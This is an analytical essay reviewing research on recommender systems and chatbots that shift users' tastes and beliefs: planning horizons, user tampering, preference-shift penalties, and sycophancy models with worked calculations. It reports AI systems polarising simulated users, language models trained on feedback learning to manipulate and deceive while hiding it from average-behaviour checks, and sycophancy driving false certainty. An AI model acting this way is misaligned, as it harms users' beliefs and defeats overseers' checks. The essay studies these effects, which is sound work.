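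A record that stopped at the tenth encounter with a new song would therefore suggest reinforcement, and one that began at the 15th would suggest satiation. The change is also small. The curve that Sguerra and colleagues fitted, which they note follows the data only loosely, rises from about 79 per cent at the second encounter to just under 80 per cent at the peak, then falls to about 75 per cent by the 40th. No one could see that rise in a single listener's record. The curve also combines many songs and many users, most of them fans of the artists, so it doesn't show that each listener's interest rose and fell in this way. Most psychological studies find the same rise and fall, but Sguerra and colleagues cite a review of 268 such curves in which sounds were the exception, with liking falling first and rising later.

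Different people may also follow different rules. To test this, Liu and colleagues had two groups read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five genres. One group of 40 people saw the genres in rotation, and another group of 38 finished each genre before starting the next. People who read comics less often than daily gave ratings 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on a nine-point scale when the genres rotated. Daily readers gave ratings 0.4 to 0.7 points higher when they read one genre at a time. For gag comics, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the average over all readers showed no significant difference.

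The daily readers' preference for long runs doesn't prove that repetition increased their interest, since they might only tire more slowly or dislike switching. The groups were also small, with 17 daily readers in one and 16 in the other. But the result means a platform can't safely estimate one rule from all its users and apply it to each of them.

To learn how one person responds to repetition, a system has to repeat items on purpose. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose for satiation begins by showing each item many times in a row. With five items and 1,000 steps, it shows each item about 20 times, which takes up a tenth of the steps in total. Halving the error of the estimates takes about four times as many showings. The method assumes that repetition lowers enjoyment, and they leave the opposite case, in which repetition builds loyalty, to future work. If a user does respond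 in that opposite way, the test itself strengthens her interest in whatever it repeats.

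## Does a system that plans ahead push the user further, and can the push be limited?

A system may give up clicks now to learn about a user. It may also give them up to change her, if the change will make her click more often later. Whether the later clicks outweigh the lost ones depends on how far ahead the system counts clicks.

Suppose a user clicks 6 times a day with her present tastes and would click 10 times a day with tastes that are easier to satisfy. The change takes five days, and the items that bring it about get only 4 clicks a day in the meantime. Over H days, leaving her tastes alone yields 6H clicks, and changing them yields

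5 · 4 + 10(H − 5) = 10H − 30.

The system loses 10 clicks in all while changing the user and then gains 4 a day, so it makes up the loss in another two and a half days. Any system that adds up clicks over more than 7.5 days does better by changing her.

| Days counted | Clicks if her tastes stay the same | Clicks if the system changes them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 20 |
| 7 | 42 | 40 |
| 8 | 48 | 50 |
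| 14 | 84 | 110 |
| 30 | 180 | 270 |

Systems with long horizons usually rely on reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find the choices that bring the highest total reward. Many of them have no fixed end date and give each day's clicks a fraction γ, the discount factor, of the previous day's weight. In this example, changing her then increases the weighted total of clicks if γ⁵ is above one third, or γ is above about 0.80. At γ = 0 the system is myopic and does not try to change her.

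The reward here is only the number of clicks, so it is the same whether the system found something the user liked or made her like something that was easy to supply.

### Can a myopic system learn to change people?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same problem for systems that predict clicks. Such a system can become more accurate by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. The paper calls any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". For a single user, this is a change in her interests, and for a whole platform it also includes hard-to-predict users leaving.

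A myopic learner is trained only on immediate reward, so the later payoff from shifting the user doesn't influence what it learns. But Krueger and colleagues found that changing the training method can expose the learner to this incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

In one of their tests, a learner chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by ½ and raises the next round's by 1, and every round also carries a fixed penalty of ½. Constant cooperation therefore yields 0 per round and constant defection yields −½. A myopic learner should still defect, because defecting always earns ½ more in the current round. For a feed, cooperating would mean showing an item that gets fewer clicks today but leaves the user easier to please tomorrow.

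Plain myopic learners almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring ones. In large populations, the learners then often cooperated. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but copies that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the lowest-scoring ones were replaced.

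Cooperation can also emerge without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even though it counted only the current round's reward. It usually repeated its last action, so its estimate for cooperating came mostly from rounds worth 0 and its estimate for defecting mostly from rounds worth −½.

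As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of the plain learners in most settings, but it didn't work well in their simulated news feed. An article at the top of that feed always raises users' interest in its topic, so some drift happens under any algorithm. With population-based training, predictions were more accurate and interests drifted faster and further. Above 60 per cent accuracy, learners with population-based training also changed interests more than equally accurate learners without it, but at low accuracy they changed them less.

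Product testing could have the same effect as this selection, although the paper doesn't study it. Suppose a company tests two versions of a feed for 14 days and keeps the one with more clicks. In the example above, it would keep the version that changes the user, by 110 clicks to 84, even if both versions optimised only for the next click. In a seven-day test, the other version would win by 42 to 40. The length of the test can therefore act as a planning horizon even if the algorithm doesn't plan that far ahead.

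Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study systems designed to plan ahead. They credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with warning that such a system might learn to use its long-term influence over users, and they call this behaviour user tampering.

The system's record doesn't include the user's interests. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An accurate causal diagram therefore needs a variable for the user's hidden interests. Because what the user reads can change those interests, the diagram also has a path from today's recommendation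 through the user's interests to tomorrow's clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the record can easily remove this path.

They then simulated a recommender of political content that used Q-learning, this time with long-term rewards. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because they then clicked more reliably on content that matched their new polarisation. The algorithm can learn this without any concept of an opinion, by finding that some sequences of items lead to more clicks than others. The simulation was much smaller than a real platform, and its users were designed so that they could be polarised, so it shows that a standard algorithm can find this strategy where it exists, but not how often it exists.

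It is also unclear how many real systems plan this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning, but De Pasquale and colleagues still called it largely experimental in 2026.

### Comparing the two kinds of system

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a myopic system with one that plans ahead and tried to limit how far each pushed users. They used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly.

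Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. The value of an item to her is the cosine of the angle between them, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. The system shows her a slate, which is a mix of items from different directions, and she chooses one. Her chance of choosing an item of a given kind is proportional to

(its share of the slate) · e^(β·value),

where β measures how reliably she picks what suits her.

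The researchers made β depend on the user's taste, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees. From an even mix of all items, a user at 80 degrees would pick items worth 0.45 on average, and a user at 270 degrees would pick items worth 0.86. These values correspond to the 6 and 10 clicks in the example above. The users start at around 130 degrees, much closer to the lower peak.

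In the model, users' tastes change by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. A user expects her future feed to exaggerate the present one. If a slate is 60 per cent one kind of item and 40 per cent another, she expects future slates to be 77 and 23 per cent. She then tends to move towards tastes that such a feed would satisfy, though she gives nine times as much weight to what she would enjoy with her present tastes.

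Carroll and colleagues trained both systems with the same learning algorithm, using a discount factor of 0 for the myopic one and 0.99 for the long-horizon one. They judged the results against two "safe shifts", changes in taste that they trust not to be especially harmful. The first is no change, so the user's initial tastes remain the standard. The second is the change that would have happened with a random recommender, which they call the user's natural preference shift.

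Their measure doesn't compare the tastes themselves. It compares how much she values the items she chose with how much she would have valued the same items with the safe tastes:

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)],

where xₜ is the item she chose at step t and uₜ is her taste at that step. The penalised systems maximise the sum of three scores with equal weights, which are the value of the chosen items by her present tastes, by her initial tastes and by the tastes she would have had with a random feed. The table gives the totals per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

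| Tastes that judge the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Her initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Her tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent, and users ended up concentrated near 270 degrees. The items they chose had almost no value when measured by their initial tastes. The penalty raised that value from −0.08 to 6.21 but cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a 30 per cent loss, though the paper calls it a slight expense, and it leaves the planner with less engagement than the unpenalised myopic system. A platform that earns money from engagement would have little reason to accept the penalty.

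The myopic system also changed its users' tastes, in the same direction as the planner but less strongly. The items users chose were worth 5.71 by their tastes at the time and 1.99 by their initial tastes, a gap about half as large as the planner's. Every slate changes the user's tastes, and a system that ignores the future does nothing to prevent this. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change someone's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. Most of the systems in the earlier models were also myopic, including the recommender in Rossi and colleagues' model, which could move the reader to the opposite side of the issue.

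The penalised planner's results also show a weakness in the measure. Its items were worth more by the users' initial tastes (6.21) than by their tastes at the time (5.28), so D was negative. The users' tastes must have changed anyway, while the system kept serving their initial ones. A negative D counts in the system's favour, although it is not clear that serving outdated tastes is good.

### Can a platform estimate the shift in advance?

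These results assume full knowledge of how tastes change. A real platform has only its records of slates and choices, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network on 7,500 such histories, each ten steps long. The network uses a user's history to estimate the probability of each taste the user might now have. The researchers converted these probabilities into predicted choices with the formula above and adjusted the network until the predictions fit the recorded choices.

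To predict the effect of a new recommender, the simulation lets it pick a slate, draws a user choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. A second network estimates a user's initial tastes from their later choices, and a third then simulates how those tastes would have developed with a different feed.

The method needs the right formula for how people choose. With a wrong formula, its estimates got worse, but so did its predictions of choices, so a platform would notice the problem. On histories like those in the training data, its estimates were nearly as good as the best possible ones. The next table compares the true and estimated sums of the three scores for the planners.

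| Planner | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the simulated users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the simulated users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model clearly separated the penalised planners from the others. The penalty also worked when the planner trained only on the learned model. But the model's estimates were too favourable to both unpenalised planners, the ones a platform would most need a warning about.

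The training data probably helped. Half the histories came from slates picked at random, and the other half from a feed that showed an even mix of everything four times out of five. A platform whose feeds are all personalised would have much less evidence about what a random feed does.

### Is a random feed a fair baseline?

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare the user with someone who had access to all content and could take it all in. They use a random feed instead because it removes the system's influence over the selection. A random feed can still change people, as it did in Rossi and colleagues' model. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, it moves everyone to the average of the catalogue, so a platform that stocks mostly sensational videos would have a sensational baseline.

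In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the catalogue was even, so the random feed favoured no direction, but tastes still drifted towards the peak at 80 degrees. This drift, which they call natural, comes from their assumption that users move towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

A change can also be natural and bad. Someone may be sliding into a gambling habit or a conspiracy theory through friends, and a system that protected this natural course would hold back content that might help. Using initial tastes as the baseline has the opposite problem, because every later change then counts as a loss. If a user changed her mind because the feed showed her good evidence, the feed could be penalized under either baseline. The paper accepts this limitation, describing its safe shifts as a cautious and incomplete list and proposing to flag large departures from them for investigation.

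### Does a longer horizon always mean a stronger push?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the horizon example. Suppose a user has two possible sets of tastes, and one action by the system moves her permanently from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, changing her is optimal for any long enough horizon. The reward lost during the change affects only how long the horizon has to be. If the change in the example took 500 days without a single click, it would still produce more clicks in total over any horizon longer than 1,250 days.

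But a longer horizon can also discourage influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust the feed less afterwards. Suppose it brings 8 clicks instead of 6 on the day a user first sees it, but reduces clicks by one on every later day. Showing it then increases total clicks only over a horizon of fewer than three days. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

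They distinguish three effects of lengthening the horizon. First, more kinds of influence become possible, since a system that looks five steps ahead cannot plan a change that takes ten. Second, a change that lowers the reward at first has more time to make up the loss. Third, the system takes delayed harms into account, provided that they eventually lower the reward. A user who is glad to have changed will never lower it, even if she would have objected beforehand, so the third effect does not protect against the change in the horizon example.

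### Whose tastes should count?

Choosing a planning horizon can't settle the matter because it doesn't determine which version of the user should judge the result. In the main example of the 2024 paper, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he doesn't want to see any, and the first exposure is worth −100 to him. It turns him into a believer, and each later exposure is worth +100. If each exposure is judged by his tastes at the time, repeated exposure has a positive total value at any horizon above two steps.

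Before the change, Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories. Afterwards, he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing them. No policy is best by both standards. His earlier preference seems the obvious one to follow, because of the story and not the mathematics. If the content were piano lessons, which he dislikes until he can play, his later preference would seem the better one to follow, even with the same numbers.

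The paper compares eight ways of choosing the judge.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Her tastes at each moment | Rewards changing her if she becomes easier to satisfy |
| Her tastes at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections, so even a one-step system can gain by changing her |
| Her initial tastes | Can lock her in, or push her towards a goal that she will come to regret |
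| The tastes she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving those tastes, and can still push her |
| Her tastes at each moment, if the system leaves their course unchanged | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Her present tastes, one step ahead | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set of tastes that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
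| Every set of tastes she could come to have, none worse off than without the system | Often leaves the system nothing to do |

Respecting someone's initial tastes can push him away from them. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him there after he is unhappy, because it still judges his life by his earlier preferences.

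The researchers' own proposal, in the last row of the table, permits influence only if every version of the user agrees that she is at least as well off as she would be without the system. For Bob, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, since it leaves him open to whatever else would have influenced him.

These examples are tiny, and the system in them knows every possible set of tastes exactly. This strengthens the argument, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information. The difficulty doesn't mean that every choice is equally bad. Carroll and colleagues observe that people help each other acceptably without any theory of changing selves, and they hope that AI systems can do the same.

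### Removing the reward for changing her

Random exploration and carefully chosen mixes of items, both discussed earlier, limit the push by restricting what the system shows, while other remedies change the reward it receives.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding a system only for effects that don't run through a protected quantity, such as the user's opinions. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, this removes the path from a recommendation through the user's interests to later clicks. In the horizon example, the system would get credit only for the clicks the user would have made if her tastes had never changed. If she would have kept clicking 4 times a day on the items meant to change her, the system would get credit for 4 clicks a day by showing them instead of 6 by not trying to change her, so trying would be worse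 over any horizon.

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty differs in that it keeps her actual clicks in the total. If her tastes would also have stayed the same under a random feed, scoring clicks in the same three ways gives 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 a day for leaving her alone. After the change, the total is 10 + 4 + 4, which is also 18, so the system never recovers what it lost during the five days. But if the easier tastes brought 12 clicks instead of 10, the system would make up that loss after 20 days. The penalty therefore discourages changing her tastes, but a large enough gain in clicks can outweigh it.

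A path-specific objective has limits too. Someone has to estimate how the unchanged user would have responded, so the baseline problem returns. The objective also removes only the reward for changing the user, who may still change as a side effect. The 2024 paper groups this method with objectives that use natural tastes, so it can also fail someone like Derek. If he would have wanted to be a poet anyway, the system is still rewarded for urging him on.

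### Steering a user away from harm

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, start from the opposite concern, that a system might ignore its influence on the user. Their platform never recommends harmful items. At each step, the user either clicks on something it recommends or finds something for herself, and what she finds may be harmful. If p is the probability that she clicks and h is the harmful share of what she finds for herself, the probability of harm is (1 − p)h. The system maximises

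p − λ(1 − p)h = (1 + λh)p − λh,

where λ is the weight on avoiding harm.

If her tastes never change, h is fixed, and this total always rises with p. The best policy is then to maximise clicks, whatever the value of λ, so even a heavy penalty for harm would not change the platform's recommendations.

The penalty starts to matter once tastes can change. In the model, the user's taste moves towards whatever she chooses but is constantly pulled back to an inherent taste, much like that of Rossi and colleagues' anchored reader. A harmless film that resembles harmful ones can now raise h. Chee and colleagues calculate how each recommendation policy changes the taste at which she settles, and adjust the policy accordingly. They prove that it can be arbitrarily bad to instead find the best recommendations for her present taste, work out what taste they lead her to, and repeat, because the first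 step leaves out λ every time.

They tested the method with tastes and films estimated from MovieLens ratings. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parents' guide gave it the worst rating in any category, such as violence or profanity. For each genre, they used 100 films and simulated how the tastes of 100 users changed. The table shows two of the five genres, with the user at her resting taste.

| Policy | Action: clicks | Action: harm | Science fiction: clicks | Science fiction: harm |
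|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for changing tastes | 0.810 | 0.055 | 0.812 | 0.037 |
| Treats tastes as fixed | 0.778 | 0.071 | 0.749 | 0.054 |
| Random | 0.487 | 0.162 | 0.385 | 0.129 |

Compared with the policy that treats tastes as fixed, the method reduced harm by 23 per cent for action films and by 31 per cent for science fiction, and it also got more clicks. The paper reports less harm and more clicks in every genre, but for fantasy films the fixed-taste policy got slightly more clicks with the same rate of harm.

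The paper also proves that the user has a single resting taste, but only under an extremely strict condition. For the experiment's 100 films, 12 dimensions and weights, the condition requires her inherent preferences for any two films to differ by less than 0.1%. The rescaling of vectors that Chee and colleagues describe leaves those preferences unchanged, so it can't always meet the condition, contrary to what they write. The results for realistic users therefore depend on the simulation.

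The random feed, which served as a safe baseline in Carroll and colleagues' work, did worst here. It attracted few clicks, so users searched on their own more often. The best policy succeeded by changing users' tastes, choosing films that they would come to like and that would keep them away from harmful ones. Whether this planned influence is acceptable depends on who decides what counts as harmful. Of the entries in the 2024 list, it is closest to the one where designers choose which tastes are correct.

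### Language models trained on user feedback

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues liken this to scoring replies by the user's final tastes, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Flattery, a confident tone or the omission of awkward facts can therefore raise the score even if the model doesn't plan beyond one reply.

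In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up, and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation. Further safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

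The users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how many real people would be susceptible. In a case involving real users, OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an April update had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it withdrew the update within days. In a trial before the release, a small number of users had seemed to like the new version. This fits the concern about selecting systems by how well users respond to them. But people may have liked agreeable replies from the start, so the episode isn't evidence that the model changed what they wanted.

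## What happens when the loop runs through conversation?

An agreeable chatbot may change what a user believes without changing her tastes. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) retells the case of an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether this can happen only to someone who reasons badly. The simulated user in the paper draws the correct conclusion from every reply, given what she assumes about the chatbot, but she can still become almost certain of something false.

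### One round of the conversation

The user and the chatbot discuss a single claim, which is true. She starts out 50 per cent sure of it. Each round has four steps.

1. She says whether she thinks the claim is true. Chance decides her answer in proportion to her belief, so a user who is 70 per cent sure says "true" 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two new facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
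3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability s, it picks the reply that will most strengthen the view she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it correctly.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of the claim by how much likelier the reported fact would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

The quantity s is the sycophancy rate, which Chandra and colleagues write as π. Konigsberg traces the design to Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender can sway a rational receiver by choosing what to reveal.

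Chandra and colleagues compare two chatbots and two users. When the inventing bot is being sycophantic, it can report something false. The factual bot can only choose between the two true facts. The unaware user assumes every reply is honest. The informed user knows how the chatbot works but doesn't know s. She starts by considering every value of s from 0 to 1 equally likely, and revises this estimate together with her belief in the claim.

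For each setting, the researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds. They counted the conversations that led to false certainty, which here means that the user at any point became more than 99 per cent sure that the claim was false. Their baseline is the same conversation at s = 0.

| Bot | User | How often false certainty occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing | Unaware | Above the baseline at s = 0.1 and rising to half of all conversations at s = 1 |
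| Factual | Unaware | Less often, but still above the baseline at s = 0.1 and rising with s |
| Inventing | Informed | Much less often; above the baseline for s from 0.1 to 0.5, and declining from 0.6 |
| Factual | Informed | Less often than with the unaware user, but above the baseline from s = 0.2 and more often than with the inventing bot |

### When does a false belief sustain itself?

These counts include users who became falsely certain for a few rounds and then recovered. Following the unaware user's belief step by step can separate these users from those who stay wrong. The results below come from working through the paper's rules and don't appear in the paper.

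If p is the probability she gives to the claim, her log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when she is undecided. A supporting fact has probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false, so each reply moves her log-odds up or down by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. To be 99 per cent sure of either answer, she needs log-odds of 4.6 in that direction. Starting undecided, she needs at least twelve net steps, because eleven take her to 98.9 per cent and twelve to 99.2.

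With the inventing bot, a sycophantic reply supports the truth only if she has just voiced the truth, which happens with probability p. An honest reply supports it with probability 0.6. The chance that her next step goes towards the truth is therefore

s·p + 0.6(1 − s).

When she is nearly certain of the falsehood, p is close to 0 and only the second term remains. Her false belief sustains itself if that term is below one half, which requires s to be above 1/6. Below that value, honest replies outnumber misleading ones even for a user who always voices the false view, and they eventually correct her belief.

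When she voices the false view, the factual bot can support her only if at least one of the two facts points the wrong way. Both facts point towards the truth 36 per cent of the time, and then the bot has to contradict her. When she is nearly certain of the false view, her chance of moving a step towards the truth is 0.36s + 0.6(1 − s), which is below one half only if s exceeds 5/12.

| Sycophancy rate s | Ever reaches false certainty, inventing bot | Ever reaches false certainty, factual bot |
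|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6.4% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

These percentages are for a conversation without a time limit, so some are higher than 100 rounds would produce. They rank in the same order as the paper's results. Konigsberg, who simulated the model again, reports a rate of about 45 per cent for unaware users at a high sycophancy rate.

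At s = 0.1, every user who reaches false certainty eventually returns to being undecided, but this takes about 135 rounds on average, longer than the simulated conversations last. At s = 0.5, a falsely certain user talking to the inventing bot has about a one in 2,500 chance of ever returning. With the factual bot, nearly half return, because 0.5 is only slightly above the threshold of 5/12.

When s is above 1/6, the inventing bot's loop has a tipping point at p = 0.6 − 0.1/s, where p is equally likely to step up or down. At s = 0.5, the tipping point is 40 per cent. A user who starts undecided, at 50 per cent, is above it, but one misleading reply takes her down to exactly 40 per cent, and after a second the loop tends to carry her further down.

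Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invents facts at random, whatever the user says. Its replies support the truth with probability 0.5s + 0.6(1 − s), or 0.6 − 0.1s, which is above one half for every s below 1. The bot can mislead a user by chance, but her belief doesn't affect its errors, so the loop is open and no false belief can sustain itself. At s = 0.8, about 14 per cent of unaware users would reach false certainty within 100 rounds, and all of them would return to the truth if they kept talking.

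The thresholds of 1/6 and 5/12 depend on how reliable honest facts are. If a fact points towards the truth with probability a, the inventing bot's threshold is 1 − 1/(2a) and the factual bot's is (a − 0.5)/(a(1 − a)).

| Chance that an honest fact points to the truth | Threshold, inventing bot | Threshold, factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
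| 0.80 | 0.38 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | none |

A little sycophancy is enough to keep a user wrong on questions where the evidence is weak, such as whether an obscure theory of physics holds promise. If each fact points to the right answer more than about 71 per cent of the time, a factual bot with two facts to choose from can't keep anyone wrong.

The factual bot also gets more dangerous when it has more facts to choose from. With three per round instead of two, its threshold falls from 0.42 to 0.26, and with five it falls to 0.19. With an unlimited choice, it can always find a true fact that supports her, so its threshold falls to 1/6, the same as the inventing bot's. A chatbot that searches the web is probably closer to having an unlimited choice than a choice of two.

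### The same random walk as a reinforced interest

At s = 1, the inventing bot always confirms what the user has just said. Her log-odds go up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p, where p is the S-shaped function φ of her current log-odds. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, an interest that clicks reinforce (positive δ) follows the same random walk. Their Theorem 2 therefore applies here, and her log-odds go to plus or minus infinity.

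Here the reinforcement comes from the chatbot's replies rather than her own clicks. The steps are also much larger, 0.41 instead of at most 0.01. On average, she becomes 99 per cent sure of one answer or the other after about 17 replies, whereas a comparable change took hundreds of showings in the click model.

Larger steps also give chance more influence over her final belief. In Chandra and colleagues' model at s = 1, she ends up believing the opinion she first voices only about 74 per cent of the time, although they write that this opinion decides the outcome. Early on, she may voice the other view and have that confirmed instead. Once she is two net steps to one side, she ends up on that side 90 per cent of the time. A user who has reached 99 per cent confidence has about one chance in 10¹⁴ of ever being undecided again.

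### What the informed user does differently

The informed user gives less weight to agreement. Suppose in the first round she says the claim is false and the inventing bot supports her. A sycophantic bot would have done so whether or not the claim is false, so the reply is weak evidence, and her belief that the claim is false rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the bot contradicts her, it must have been honest in that round, so she gives the reply full weight and her belief that the claim is true rises to 60 per cent. She also learns about the bot from its reply, and her estimate of s rises from 0.50 to 0.56 after agreement or falls to 0.33 after disagreement.

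False certainty becomes rarer again above s = 0.5 because she trusts the bot less. When s is high, the bot agrees with nearly everything she says, and she soon stops listening. Her belief stays near 50 per cent, so she neither becomes falsely certain nor learns the truth. At moderate values of s, the bot disagrees honestly often enough that she trusts it somewhat, and an unlucky run of replies can then mislead her.

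Sycophancy is harder to detect in a factual bot than in one that invents facts. An undecided user expects an honest bot to agree with her half the time. A fully sycophantic inventing bot always agrees, while a fully sycophantic factual bot agrees 74 per cent of the time, so each of its replies gives her about half as much information about s. The factual bot's agreement is also better evidence, and its first agreeing reply raises her confidence from 50 to 58 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the inventing bot. These figures support the suggestion by Chandra and colleagues that sycophancy leaves fainter statistical traces in selected facts than in invented ones. Errors unrelated to the user's messages leave no pattern of agreement, and at s of 0.8 or more, the bot that invents facts at random misled informed users more often than the sycophantic inventing bot did.

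The informed user's model of the bot is right except that she doesn't know s, and this limits how often she can become falsely certain. When the claim is true, the expected value of her odds against it stays at 1, where it started. False certainty requires those odds to reach 99, so averaged over all values of s, at most one informed user in 99 can ever become falsely certain. The rate for a particular s can be higher only if it is lower for others.

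The finding that awareness doesn't remove the problem is therefore weaker than it sounds. On average, informed users who are 99 per cent confident are wrong no more often than that confidence allows. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase in errors could harm many people if a billion use chatbots. That is fair if most of those chatbots have a sycophancy rate in the range where informed users do worst. The bound also holds only if the user correctly understands how the bot selects its replies, and someone who has read that chatbots flatter people knows much less.

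Konigsberg argues that awareness protects the user but not the people she talks to later. In 120,465 simulated trials, the user talked with a chatbot, and then a second person treated her as an honest source for ten rounds. The informed user's rate of false certainty fell to almost zero, yet she affected the listener 85 to 95 per cent as much as an unaware user did. Konigsberg attributes this to her moderate views, which raise no suspicion but still carry the bias.

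A simpler explanation is that much of what the listener loses, whether the informant is unaware or informed, is information that an honest chatbot would have supplied. The measure compares the listener with someone whose informant had talked to an honest chatbot and learned the truth. At s = 1, half the unaware users end up sure of the truth and the other half sure of the falsehood, so as a group their reports favour neither side. Informed users stay undecided, so their reports also favour neither side. The result therefore doesn't establish that informed users pass on false beliefs.

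### How sycophantic are real chatbots?

Published measurements suggest a rough range of 50 to 70 per cent for s, which would be above both thresholds, but none of them measures s itself. Batista and Griffiths (2026) summarise two of these studies in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Wang and colleagues told chatbots from seven model families that the user believed a wrong answer, and the chatbots agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average (range 46.6 to 95.1 per cent). Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but a chatbot gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases.

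An agreement rate can overstate sycophancy, because an honest reply may also agree with a mistaken user. In the inventing model, honest replies support a false belief 40 per cent of the time, so the average agreement rate of 63.7 per cent in Wang and colleagues' tests corresponds to a sycophancy rate, s, of about 0.40. If honest replies in those tests never agreed with the wrong answer, s would be 0.64. A false belief sustains itself when more than half the replies support it, and the average chatbot in the tests exceeded that threshold.

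On the other hand, the 14.7 per cent would be just below the inventing bot's threshold if it were treated as s. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) criticises measures of this type for counting only visible reversals under challenge as sycophancy. A chatbot that supports a user's mistake from the start has nothing to reverse, so such a measure can miss the behaviour that s describes. *Pander Score* (2026) adds that tests which score a reply as either sycophantic or not overlook how strongly it supports the user. In the model, every supportive reply moves her by the same 0.41. A lukewarm "you may have a point" would presumably move a real person less than an enthusiastic endorsement, so two chatbots with the same s could have different effects.

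### What if she also hears from other people?

The simulated user has no source of information besides the chatbot. Suppose she also comes across e honest facts elsewhere for every reply she reads, each as reliable as the chatbot's honest ones. A false belief then sustains itself with the inventing bot only if

s > (1 + e)/6.

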